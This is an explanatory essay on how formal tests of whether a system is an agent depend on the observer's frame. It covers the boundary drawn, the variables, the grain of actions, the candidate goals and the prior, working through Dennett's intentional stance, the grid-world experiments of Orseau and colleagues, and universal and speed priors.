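# How Verdicts About Agency Depend on the Observer: Priors, Variables and the Grain of Actions

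## What an agency test needs from its user

Economics, artificial intelligence and much of philosophy use "agent" to mean a system that acts in order to bring something about. People, animals and firms are the usual examples, and rocks are the usual counterexample. Over the past decade, machine learning researchers have tried to turn this loose idea into formal tests. Such a test takes a record of a system's behaviour, or a model of how the system works, and returns an agency verdict, which may be a yes or no, a probability that the system is an agent, or a degree of goal-directedness. The researchers are motivated partly by safety, because a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal may do damage its designers never anticipated.

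The verdict can depend on where the user draws the boundary of the system, even when the machine stays the same. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a thermostat whose heater is rebuilt so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Because the thermostat doesn't respond to the changed effect of its output, it is not an agent under the paper's test. A system that also includes the engineers who designed the thermostat does qualify, because they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round had they known that the heater would cool. Kenton and colleagues reach similar verdicts for most products of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward signal). The training process passes, but the finished program, which no longer learns, generally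 fails.

### Dennett's stances

The idea behind the formal tests comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the object's actual state and the laws of nature, as a repairman does when he knows that a computer standing in flood water will not work. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the object will do what its maker built it to do, which is how nearly everyone predicts when an alarm clock will ring.

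Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then expect it to do whatever serves those wants based on those beliefs. This was already the only practical method for playing against the best chess computers in 1971, because their programs had grown too complex even for their designers to follow. An opponent could still look for the computer's best move and expect the computer to play it.

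Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, held that a system has beliefs and desires in the full sense of the words if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity. He raised the objection that any object fits some goal. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He answered that this description gives the observer no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and the desire to match. In a chess game, by contrast, assuming that the player wants to win narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. The formal tests follow Dennett in requiring that a goal help predict behaviour as well as fit it.

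### Basic terms

A mouse in a row of three squares can illustrate the five terms that recur below. It starts in the middle square, with cheese at one end of the row.

- A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system picks an action given what it observes. Example: go towards the smell of cheese four times out of five.
- A utility function scores outcomes and stands for a goal. Example: 1 if the mouse gets the cheese, 0 if it does not.
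- A prior is the set of probabilities that an observer gives to hypotheses before seeing the system behave. Example: even odds that the mouse is after the cheese or that it turns right whatever happens.
- A causal model is a set of variables with arrows and equations that specify how each responds to changes in the others. Example: the mouse's choice determines its position, unless it slips on ice, and its position determines whether it eats.
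- An intervention changes part of a causal model from outside and lets the rest respond. Example: the experimenter lifts the mouse into the left-hand square.

An intervention can also change the rule that determines a variable. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the other end for all future runs, the link between position and eating changes, and a mouse that gets enough runs to learn this can change its policy.

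### Three kinds of test

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system's recorded behaviour. The first is that the system is a device, in which a rule leads directly from inputs to outputs without mentioning a goal. The second is that it is an agent, which picks the best action for some utility function but sometimes errs. The observer calculates how probable the behaviour is under each hypothesis, then uses Bayes' rule to combine this with a prior and get the probability that the system is an agent. In one of the paper's informal examples, Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. In another, a mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, the part of DeepMind's Go program that proposes moves, is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go"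 is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

Kenton and colleagues test for agency by intervening instead of watching. They change how a system's actions affect the world, make sure the system has a chance to learn of the change, and see whether its policy adapts. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably set a different price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider. The test yields a yes or a no, and a diagram of which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

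In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how well a goal predicts actions. The user chooses a variable that might be a decision, a variable that the decision might aim to influence, and a utility function. The method then predicts how something pursuing that utility would behave at every level of competence, with as few further assumptions as possible. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the margin by which the best of these predictions beats uniform chance. It is a matter of degree and is always relative to the goal or family of goals the user specified.

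Researchers disagree about what an agency test should examine. Kenton and colleagues object that a record of behaviour cannot distinguish the rock in the pipe from something that blocks the pipe on purpose, since both do the same thing. They add that when a system makes only one two-way choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. MacDermott and colleagues object that the intervention test works only after somebody has labelled by hand which variables are rules and which are governed by them. All three tests need some input of this kind from the user.

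### The frame

Orseau and colleagues state that they assume "a clearly identified system" whose inputs and outputs come at discrete time steps. The user therefore has to identify the system and divide time into steps. The table lists what the user must fix before running each test.

| The user fixes | Comparing agent and device | Intervening on the world | Scoring a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Which object is the system, and what counts as its input and output | Whether the designer or the training process belongs to the system | Which variables could be the system's decisions |
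| Variables | What a device can respond to, such as the cell in front of it and its own last move | Everything in the causal model, with the rule behind each variable | What the decision can depend on and what it can affect |
| Grain of actions and time | For instance four possible moves, one per step | The values each variable can take, and which finer variables to merge | The list of available actions |
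| Candidate goals | A set of utility functions, such as reaching one of four balloons | No list in advance, but only a variable in the model can turn out to be the goal | One utility function, or a family of them |
| Prior | Weights on agents, on devices and on each particular goal or rule | None | None; uniform chance serves as the baseline |

This whole list is called a frame. The term comes from *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), which argues that every measurement of agency needs one. The paper lists four parts: a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The list used here has separate entries for the grain and the prior, so that either can be varied while the rest stays fixed.

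How well an agent's goals predict its behaviour depends on the grain, or how finely the observer describes that behaviour. Dennett noted that the intentional stance is notoriously bad at predicting a stock trader's exact purchases and sales, but can be very good at predicting that the trader will not buy utilities today. The trader and the trader's goals are the same in both predictions.

A critic can say that the thermostat and the thermostat with its engineers are two systems, which may well get different verdicts. This objection seems right, and it makes the choice of boundary weaker evidence that verdicts about agency depend on the observer. It doesn't apply to the other entries, because an observer who adds a variable to the model of a mouse, or changes the prior, is still judging the same mouse.

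### Dependent, arbitrary, or without a fact

"The verdict depends on the frame", "the choice of frame is arbitrary" and "there is no fact about what is an agent" are different claims that need different evidence, though it is easy to move from each to the next.

To show that verdicts depend on the frame, one needs only a single system that gets different verdicts under two frames. This result alone shows little. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody infers that air has no temperature. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) reports that the philosopher Donald Davidson used this comparison to argue that rival interpretations of a person's mind are harmless. Dennett thought the comparison too reassuring. Temperature readings can be converted from one scale to the other, so they never conflict. No such rule converts "agent" into "device", and the two descriptions can lead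 an observer to expect different things.

Arbitrariness is a stronger claim, because it means that no good reason favours one frame over another. Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles might select a frame and suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate. If such a principle holds up, frames still differ, but the choice among them is no longer arbitrary. A purpose can also supply a reason. In Dennett's 1971 chess example, the opponent takes the intentional stance, the redesigner the design stance and the repairman the physical stance. Each has good grounds for the choice, and anyone can switch stances without inconsistency. Some frames are bad for any purpose. Kenton and colleagues require that a modeller be able to state how to measure and how to set every variable, which rules out many models.

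There is no fact of the matter only if nothing in the world could decide between conflicting verdicts, even after all the evidence is in. Dennett believed that this can happen. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella differently and bet on what she will do next. Sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, both do much better than chance, and neither can find a pattern in their losses that would improve their theory. Dennett held that both have found a real pattern and that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella believes.

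But Brown and Jones disagree only about which beliefs Ella has, not about whether she has any. On whether a creature has beliefs at all, Dennett was much less permissive, at least by 1981. He imagined Martians who could predict human beings particle by particle and had no need of the intentional stance. If they never saw a stockbroker as ordering shares, they would miss the objective fact that countless other movements of finger and voice would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He also admitted that his earlier writing had invited the view that a creature can be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, and said that he now wanted to discourage it. The 1971 paper does open by saying that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategies for predicting it.

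Later readers have disagreed over the same point. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary written for AI safety researchers, concludes that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but that there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models the system for a given observer. Alex Flint, in a review posted beneath it, kept only the first claim, reading Dennett as saying that nothing in the world settles whether a system, even a human being, truly is an agent. Dennett's own view was that the decision to adopt the stance is "free", while its success or failure once adopted is "perfectly objective". This makes the verdict a matter of fact once the frame is chosen, but leaves open whether anything beyond convenience should guide that choice.

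Six cases can help to settle this. In each, the verdict changes when the observer changes the frame, so each supports the claim of dependence almost by construction. It is harder to tell whether they support either of the stronger claims, which concern frames that give opposite verdicts. The first is about whether there is a reason to trust one over the other. The second is about whether more evidence about the system could supply a reason if there is none.

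## A triangle in a grid world: the observer's hypotheses

Orseau and colleagues tried their test on a yellow triangle that moves around a small grid of walls and corridors. Four balloons, one each in red, green, blue and magenta, sit at fixed places in the grid. At each step the triangle tries to move up, down, left or right, and walls block it. The experimenter supplies every move, so the triangle has no inner workings to examine. If two observers watch the same run and disagree about it, it is because they started from different hypotheses or gave them different weights.

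### Devices and agents in the grid

A device in this experiment has only two inputs: the kind of cell ahead of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and its last move, which also determines which direction counts as "ahead". Six kinds of cell and four last moves make 24 possible situations. A device is a rule that assigns a move to each situation, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. Devices may also be partly random. The rule then assigns each situation a mix of the four moves, and the observer treats every mix as equally likely beforehand.

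If the triangle has been in a situation n times before and made a particular move on k of those occasions, averaging over all these devices gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) that it makes that move this time. On the first visit, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move on every visit, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on.

An agent, by contrast, is trying to reach one of the four balloons. The observer infers the goal from the moves, a method known as inverse planning. For each balloon, the observer finds the best move or moves from every cell. An agent trying to reach that balloon makes a best move with probability 1 − ε, choosing at random if there are several, and makes one of the other moves with probability ε, each equally likely. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε, so it averages over every value from 0 to 1, and then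 over the four balloons with a weight of 1/4 each.

For a single balloon, a run of T moves without an error has a probability of 1/(T + 1), which shrinks further at every step where several moves were equally good. Errors make the run much less probable because the observer also divides by the number of ways of placing that many errors among T moves and, for each error, by the number of wrong moves available.

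These probabilities are tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to the whole run. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. For comparison, a fair four-sided die scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats, on any move. Over twenty flawless moves towards a balloon, with no ties, the agent hypothesis scores about ln 4 + ln 21 = 4.4 nats, compared with 27.7 for the die.

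The last step is Bayes' rule. Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each, and assume that one of the two must explain the run. For any prior,

odds of "agent" after the run = odds before the run × e^(device cost − agent cost).

The run in which the triangle circles for 25 moves is easy to check by hand. In a tight circle the triangle meets only four situations, one of them seven times and the others six times each, and it responds to each situation the same way every time. Under the device hypothesis, six identical responses have a probability of 1/84 and seven have 1/120, so the negative log probability of the run is 3 × ln 84 + ln 120 = 18.08 nats. The paper gives 18.01, apparently by mistake, since its final probabilities fit 18.08. The agent hypothesis gives 37.48 nats, which is worse than the die hypothesis at 34.66.

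### The six runs

The table gives the published costs for all six runs. The last column shows the prior odds at which an observer would switch to the opposite verdict.

| Run | Device cost | Agent cost | Verdict from even odds | Prior odds that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device | Over 260 million to 1 for agents |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent | 944 to 1 against agents |
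| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 against agents |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device | About 114 billion to 1 for agents |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device | About 12 to 1 for agents |
| Changing balloons, if agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device | About 1 trillion to 1 for agents |
| Changing balloons, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 against agents |

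(For the wall-following run, the final probabilities printed in the paper imply a gap of 17.24 nats, but the two costs differ by 25.46. The table relies on the costs. The verdict is "device" on either figure.)

Most of these verdicts agree with common sense. In the wall-following run, the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the triangle's moves without any goal, though Orseau and colleagues admit it is tempting to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". More surprisingly, the run in which the triangle takes 66 moves to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do, is about a hundred times stronger evidence for agency than the direct run. The slow run contains more moves, and something that can see only one cell ahead would be unlikely to reach the blue balloon even by a clumsy route.

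### How much the prior matters

The triangle's direct run to the magenta balloon is about 944 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis, a difference of 6.85 nats. An observer who starts from even odds ends up 99.9% sure that the triangle is an agent. An observer who starts with odds below 1 to 944 that it is an agent sees the same moves and concludes that it is a device. Such low starting odds could be reasonable for someone filming a windy courtyard, where thousands of leaves blow past for every beetle that walks through.

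More evidence can overcome a prior like this. Suppose an observer puts the odds of an agent at 1 to 10,000. After the direct run, the odds are still about 1 to 11, so the verdict is "device". If the same observer had watched the slow run instead, the odds would have risen to about 10 to 1 in favour of "agent".

A much smaller change in the prior odds would reverse the verdict on the random run. Its gap is 2.47 nats, so an observer who starts with odds above 12 to 1 in favour of agents will call the random walker an agent. A zoologist reading the track of a radio-collared animal would start with odds well above that.

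The 92% probability of "device" that the paper reports for this run deserves little trust, even with equal prior odds. The moves were random, and modelling them as rolls of a four-sided die would have taken less than 139 nats, beating both hypotheses. But the die is not among the observer's hypotheses, so the verdict only shows which of two poor explanations fits less badly. Coincidence also contributed a lot to the result. Four times, the triangle had just tried to move up and was facing a wall, and each time it happened to go right. Under the device hypothesis this is a habit, so those four moves take 2.0 fewer nats to encode than they would with the die, a difference equal to most of the device hypothesis's lead over its rival.

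The layout of the grid also affects this verdict. To move at random, an agent needs an error rate of three quarters in cells with one best move and one half in cells with two equally good moves. No single error rate therefore reproduces a random walk on a grid with both kinds of cell, which probably explains why the best fit in the experiment was around 0.6. In a maze where every cell had only one best move, describing 100 random moves under the agent hypothesis would typically take about 141 nats. That is slightly less than the device hypothesis takes in the published run, so the observer could classify pure noise as an agent with a very high error rate.

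### Hypotheses missing from the list

In the sixth run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this well. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps one goal for the whole run, the evidence favours "device" by about a trillion to one.

Orseau and colleagues then let agents change goals, an idea they took from research on how people infer one another's intentions. At step t, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a new one. This lowers the negative log-likelihood under the agent hypothesis from 92.14 to 30.30 nats and leaves the device hypothesis's unchanged. The evidence now favours "agent" by about 700 trillion to one. An observer would have to multiply the prior odds on "agent" by about 7 × 10^26 to get the same shift from the prior alone.

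A low prior and a missing hypothesis have very different effects. Suppose an observer thinks there is one chance in a billion that agents switch goals. This raises the switching explanation's total by ln(10^9), or 20.7 nats, to 51.0. That is still well below the device's 64.49, so the verdict is "agent". But an observer who has left goal-switching off the list will remain unpersuaded however long a run of this kind lasts, because Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the hypotheses already there.

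Allowing for goal-switching doesn't make the other runs look more like the work of an agent, so it isn't a serious objection that Orseau and colleagues introduced it for the one run that needed it. When an agent never switches goals, the extra hypothesis adds at most ln(t + 1) nats to the agent's log loss, which is less than 4 nats after 50 moves. The paper reports that the other five runs come out much the same either way. Allowing for switching may therefore raise the log loss by a few nats or lower it by more than sixty. That is a good reason to include the hypothesis, so in this case, at least, the choice between the two frames is not arbitrary.

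The same reasoning applies to devices, though, and the devices in this experiment can detect a balloon only when they are facing it from the next cell. If they could also sense the direction of the magenta balloon, "move towards magenta" would be a simple rule from inputs to outputs, and the direct run would no longer be good evidence for a goal.

Richer devices can predict behaviour well in practice. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) predict behaviour with short programs called scripts, such as "patrol the border, and chase anyone you find". From the start of a run, a language model generates many candidate scripts. The method then weights them by Bayes' rule, assuming an error rate much like the one that Orseau and colleagues give their agents. In tests in a grid world with coloured blocks and in a simulated household, the scripts were up to 50% more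 accurate than three rival methods, one of which infers beliefs and goals. They also predicted the moves of human players in the grid world about as well as other people could.

The grid-world result is less impressive than it sounds, because ten hand-written scripts generated the behaviour. That caveat doesn't apply to the human players or to the household robot, which a language model controlled. The experiment compared predictions, not agency verdicts, but one of the ten scripts raises a problem for such verdicts. It uses a shortest-path algorithm to search for green blocks. Jha and colleagues count this as a script, but an observer who used the 2018 test and included green blocks among the goals would probably attribute the same behaviour to an agent.

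Xu and Rivera (2024) replace the devices altogether in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They note that the 2018 test had been run only in small grid worlds, and they propose a related test that is easier to compute. It measures how much more likely a policy is to result from drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it than from drawing a policy at random. They again give the two hypotheses equal prior probability. In artificial environments with ten states, the policies that scored as goal-directed tended to keep more states within reach and to avoid actions that left the state unchanged.

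The random policies in this comparison are not weighted by simplicity, so always turning right is as improbable as any other complete list of responses. The baseline therefore gives repetitive behavior no extra probability. A circling triangle might then count as goal-directed, since circling would be optimal if the moves around the circle were rewarded, whereas Orseau and colleagues had found overwhelming evidence that it was a device.

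### Adding a goal

The observer can also change the list of goals. In the wall-following run, none of the four balloons explains the moves, but adding a fifth goal, "stay by the wall", would help very little. A triangle next to a straight wall stays by it whether it goes forwards, goes backwards or bumps into the wall, so the goal permits three of the four moves and predicts almost nothing. Its log loss over 30 moves would be about 38 nats, compared with 20.09 for the device hypothesis in the published run.

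A more demanding goal would reverse the verdict. Suppose the triangle is patrolling, always heading for the stretch of wall it has left unvisited for longest. Once it has set off in one direction, there is only one best move at each step. Under the agent hypothesis, a flawless patrol of 30 moves would take about 5.7 nats to encode: ln 5 for the choice among five goals, ln 31 for the unknown error rate and ln 2 for the initial direction. The evidence would favour "agent" by more than a million to one. The triangle's moves are the same as before, and the verdict changes only because the observer has also considered patrolling as a possible goal.

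The observer could also add an even stranger goal, that of an agent that values every outcome equally. Abel and colleagues point to a classical result that this goal is consistent with any behaviour. Adding it to the 2018 test is mostly harmless, because an agent with no preferences picks its moves at random and so predicts no better than the die. In the random run, however, the die was the best explanation available. An agent with no preferences can't make errors, so it needs no error rate, and as one of five goals it would come to about 140 nats, against 141.64 for the device. The observer would then favour calling the random walker an agent with no preferences, by odds of at least 4 to 1.

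Simon McGregor, a co-author of the 2018 paper, has since questioned whether goals can separate agents from devices at all. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider every possible combination of a goal and an environment that a system might believe it is in. They prove that for any system whose behaviour involves no randomness, some combination makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The proof uses a contrived example in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for tests like the one from 2018. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they add that the 2018 test assumes that there are well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

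The theorem only partly undermines the 2018 test, because it shows that a suitable goal always exists, but a Bayesian observer must also assign that goal a prior probability. There are 4^20 possible sequences of 20 moves, and a contrived goal for each one. If the observer spreads the prior evenly over these goals, each sequence has probability 1/4^20, the same as under the die. Contrived goals therefore explain the moves no better than the die does unless the observer favours some of them in advance.

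The theorem does rule out a test that only checks whether some goal fits. The observer also needs a principle for weighting goals, and "reach the balloon" has an advantage only because the observer gave it one. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework lacks such a principle. They doubt that explaining a real system by a contrived goal would ever be useful, and suspect that an answer may come from studying agents with limited memory or computing power. One popular candidate is to weight every goal and every device by the length of its shortest description.

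### The rock in the pipe

The experiment's formulas support the objection by Kenton and colleagues that a goal can't shorten the description of a single two-way choice. Suppose a system always faces the same situation and has two possible actions and two possible goals, one favouring each action. The agent and device hypotheses then give exactly the same probability to every sequence of actions, so the verdict stays at the prior no matter how many actions the observer sees.

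With a second situation, the evidence can distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose a thermostat can sense "cold" or "warm" and switch a heater on or off, and the two possible goals are "keep the room warm" and "keep it cool". After 100 correct responses, half of them in each situation, the evidence favours "agent" by about 26 to 1. This is because the agent hypothesis has a single error rate for both situations, whereas under the device hypothesis, the response to each situation has to be learned separately. Since the lead depends on this detail of the set-up, it gives little reason to stop treating the thermostat as a borderline case.

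The other objection by Kenton and colleagues, that the test may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent, also applies to these formulas. Suppose that at each moment the rock could stay put or roll in one of three directions, that its surroundings never change, and that "block the pipe" is one of four candidate goals. The probability that the rock lies still for T moments is 6/((T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3)) under the device hypothesis and about 1/(4(T + 1)) under the agent hypothesis. The evidence therefore favours "agent" by a factor of (T + 2)(T + 3)/24, which grows the longer the rock lies still, from 6.5 after ten moments to about 438 after a hundred.

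A defender of the test could blame this on a badly chosen class of devices. Under the device hypothesis, the observer has to estimate the probability of each of four moves, while under the agent hypothesis there is only an error rate to estimate. The observer can correct for this by giving extra weight to the simplest devices, those that always make the same move apart from occasional errors. If the class contains only these devices, the two hypotheses predict the rock equally well and the verdict depends only on the prior. Lengthening the list of goals helps less, since even with a million equally likely goals the verdict would still turn to "agent" after about 2,450 moments.

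The defender's better reply is to collect a more varied record. The test takes account of what a system observes as well as what it does, so the observer can widen the pipe halfway through. Something that wanted to block the pipe would then have to move, so every moment the rock stays where it is counts as an error. After 50 moments in the narrow pipe and 50 in the wide one, the agent hypothesis has a loss of about 128 nats, while the hypothesis of a device that responds to the pipe's width has a loss of about 20. The verdict is now "device" by a very large margin, unless the observer has also listed "stay put" as a goal.

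Anyone who replies this way concedes a good deal to Kenton and colleagues, whose own test is to make such changes and see whether the system adapts. But the observer has to divide up the variables before applying that test, as Kenton and colleagues agreed in an online discussion of the paper. If nobody ever alters the pipe, "it stays where it is" and "it wants to block the pipe" predict the same thing at every moment, so a longer record of the rock lying there can't favour either one.

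## A universal simplicity prior: can more data settle it?

In the grid world, a longer run of moves could overcome prior odds of 10,000 to 1 against agents. This suggests that observers with very different priors will eventually agree if they keep watching, provided that each has included the right explanation among those they consider. In the goal-switching run, that explanation was missing. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from 1964, avoids this problem by including every explanation that a computer could calculate.

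### Weighting rules by length

The observer writes each possible rule as a program, a string of zeros and ones, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 20-bit rule starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 30-bit one. Orseau and colleagues recommend this prior for devices when computing power is not a constraint, and suggest that the observer could weight utility functions the same way.

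Suppose the right rule is ℓ bits long. The weighted average of all the rules gives any run at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that the right rule gives it. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, call this property dominance. However long the run, the observer's total log loss is at most ℓ bits more than that of somebody who knew the rule from the start. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the bias in the prior "quickly vanishes with evidence".

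The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it. Choosing this machine amounts to choosing a programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. Anyone can run programs from language A in language B by putting a translator in front of them, so the shortest description of an object in B exceeds its shortest description in A by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every object. A 300-bit translator can distort a comparison based on ten observations, but it makes little difference with a million bits of data. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* adds that the translator's length is reasonable for "reasonable" machines, but this doesn't settle which machines are reasonable.

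### A ceiling on the evidence

When the question is "agent or device?", the constant never stops mattering. Suppose somebody writes a planner, a program of c bits that takes any goal and calculates how likely an agent with that goal is to make each move, errors included. Putting the planner in front of a goal of ℓ bits gives a program of ℓ + c bits that turns inputs into outputs. The universal class of devices contains every such program, including those with a goal buried inside. This one makes exactly the same predictions as the agent, and its weight is 2^−c times the agent's. Adding up over all goals gives

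probability of the run under "device" ≥ 2^−c × probability of the run under "agent".

The evidence can therefore never favour "agent" by more than 2^c to 1, whatever the system does and however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues mention this limit and call the planner an "interpreter".

The derivation assumes that the observer measures goals and devices in the same language and puts no restriction on devices. It also assumes that the planner always finishes its calculation and that c includes the agent's model of its surroundings.

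A similar argument limits the evidence for "device". Suppose a device never acts at random and the goals include "do exactly what this device does", with a utility of 1 for each matching move and 0 for any other. Turning the device's program into this goal takes a fixed number of extra bits, c′. An agent with this goal has one best move at every step, so the probability of T flawless moves is 1/(T + 1), as in the grid world. If all devices are deterministic, the evidence can therefore favour "device" by at most 2^c′ × (T + 1) to 1.

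This limit rises only slowly with the length of the run. Going from a thousand moves to a million raises it about a thousandfold, or 10 bits. It would not grow at all if the observer reserved a small fixed probability for agents that never err. Devices that act at random make little difference, because the observer can include the results of their coin flips in the goal. Each fair flip adds one bit to the goal's description, but the device hypothesis also loses one bit by failing to predict the flip, so the gap still grows only with the logarithm of T.

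Neither limit prevents a confident verdict. If the shortest planner takes 500 bits, the evidence could in principle favour "agent" by 2^500 to 1. But in a language with a built-in planning command, the planner might take only 5 bits. An observer who uses that language and starts from even odds can never be more than 97% sure that anything is an agent, however long they watch it.

The grid world has no such ceiling. Its devices respond only to the cell ahead and their own last move. Suppose two junctions look the same to a device, but the way to the balloon is up at one and down at the other. If the triangle passes both equally often and always chooses correctly, the probability of the run under the device hypothesis at least halves, on average, at each junction. Under the agent hypothesis, the probability of the whole run falls only by a factor of T + 1 and a fixed factor for the choice of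 balloon. More data can settle the verdict here because the observer has excluded any device that can plan.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) answers the general complaint about the choice of language by arguing that the choice matters only for short sequences, and that an observer can lengthen a short sequence by putting all of scientific knowledge in front of it. This is a good reply when the aim is to predict what comes next, but it doesn't help here, because an agent and the device built from it predict the same moves however long the sequence is.

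A better defence is that a planner joined to a goal should count as an agent even when it isn't described as one. This seems right, but it changes the test, because the observer would now have to find the shortest program for the behaviour and check whether it contains a planner. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, and it may differ from one programming language to another.

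### Looking for a neutral language

A neutral language would remove some of the arbitrariness, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, report that nobody has found one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight languages by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some trusted machine, but somebody still has to choose that machine.

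Leike and Hutter also show how much harm a bad choice of language can do. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is a language in which AIXI starts out nearly certain that the world will behave normally while it follows the policy and will withhold all reward for ever if it deviates. AIXI then sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so, and so never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. If ε is 1/1000, translating a program from an ordinary language into this one adds only about 10 bits.

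The same trick works on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's rewards over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. Changing the language that defines the prior can bring an agent that does nothing close to the maximum score, or AIXI close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

These results bear on the agency test because Orseau and colleagues suggest AIXI as the planner for a fully general version. AIXI isn't computable, so the ceiling of 2^c doesn't apply to that version. But any deterministic system that a computer can simulate still has a ceiling, since the simulation is itself a device. If the simulation takes ℓ bits, the evidence for "agent" can't exceed 2^ℓ to 1.

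### Charging for running time

Orseau and colleagues propose using the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, as a remedy. It favours programs that are fast as well as short. In the version from Filan, Hutter and Leike's *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to produce the run has a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does.

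This penalises devices that contain a planner. A planner that checks every sequence of 20 moves, with four options for each move, checks about a trillion sequences, which adds a penalty of around 40 bits. If it must look ahead to the end of the run and has no shortcut, its running time grows exponentially with T, and so does the ceiling on the evidence for "agent". In a small grid, however, one calculation gives the best move from every cell, so the running time and the ceiling grow only in proportion to T. Real machines and animals also choose their moves in a feasible amount of time. A simulation that keeps pace with them is also a device, so the evidence cannot keep growing exponentially.

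Some good reasons to use a speed prior have nothing to do with agency. Filan and colleagues prove that theirs still predicts well, with the number of mistakes growing only logarithmically on any deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time. An observer with limited time also has reason to prefer explanations that are quick to use.

The way the test would apply the prior is harder to justify. It would penalize devices for their running time but not agents for their planning, so Orseau and colleagues warn that "everything may look like an agent". To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty for agents, so that a goal of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−2ℓ.

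Whether this compensates too little or too much depends on details they leave open. They cite both Schmidhuber's speed prior and the 2016 version. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weight of 2^−2ℓ/t, so it already doubles the length penalty for devices. The table compares the options for a 100-bit planner that takes 2^30 steps, assuming that no other device explains the run better.

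| Weight on agents | Weight on devices | Evidence with a 60-bit goal | Evidence with a 200-bit goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−ℓ | 2^−ℓ/t | 2^130 to 1 for "agent" | 2^130 to 1 for "agent" |
| 2^−2ℓ | 2^−ℓ/t | 2^70 to 1 for "agent" | 2^70 to 1 for "device" |
| 2^−2ℓ | 2^−2ℓ/t | 2^230 to 1 for "agent" | 2^230 to 1 for "agent" |

In the middle row, a system with a simple goal is an agent and one with a complicated goal is a device, although both plan equally well. A person might then count as a device because human goals take so long to describe. Nothing in the theory favours doubling the penalty over tripling it. Orseau and colleagues offer doubling as an example, meant to stop too many things from counting as agents. The observer therefore needs some idea of which things are agents before choosing the multiplier, so this part of the remedy stipulates the answer.

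### Which goal?

Even an observer who is certain that a system is an agent may be unable to tell what it wants, because many rewards can fit the same behaviour. In the simplest example, a reward of zero fits any behaviour. Abel and colleagues trace this example to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggest a heuristic for choosing among the rewards that fit, which is to pick the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

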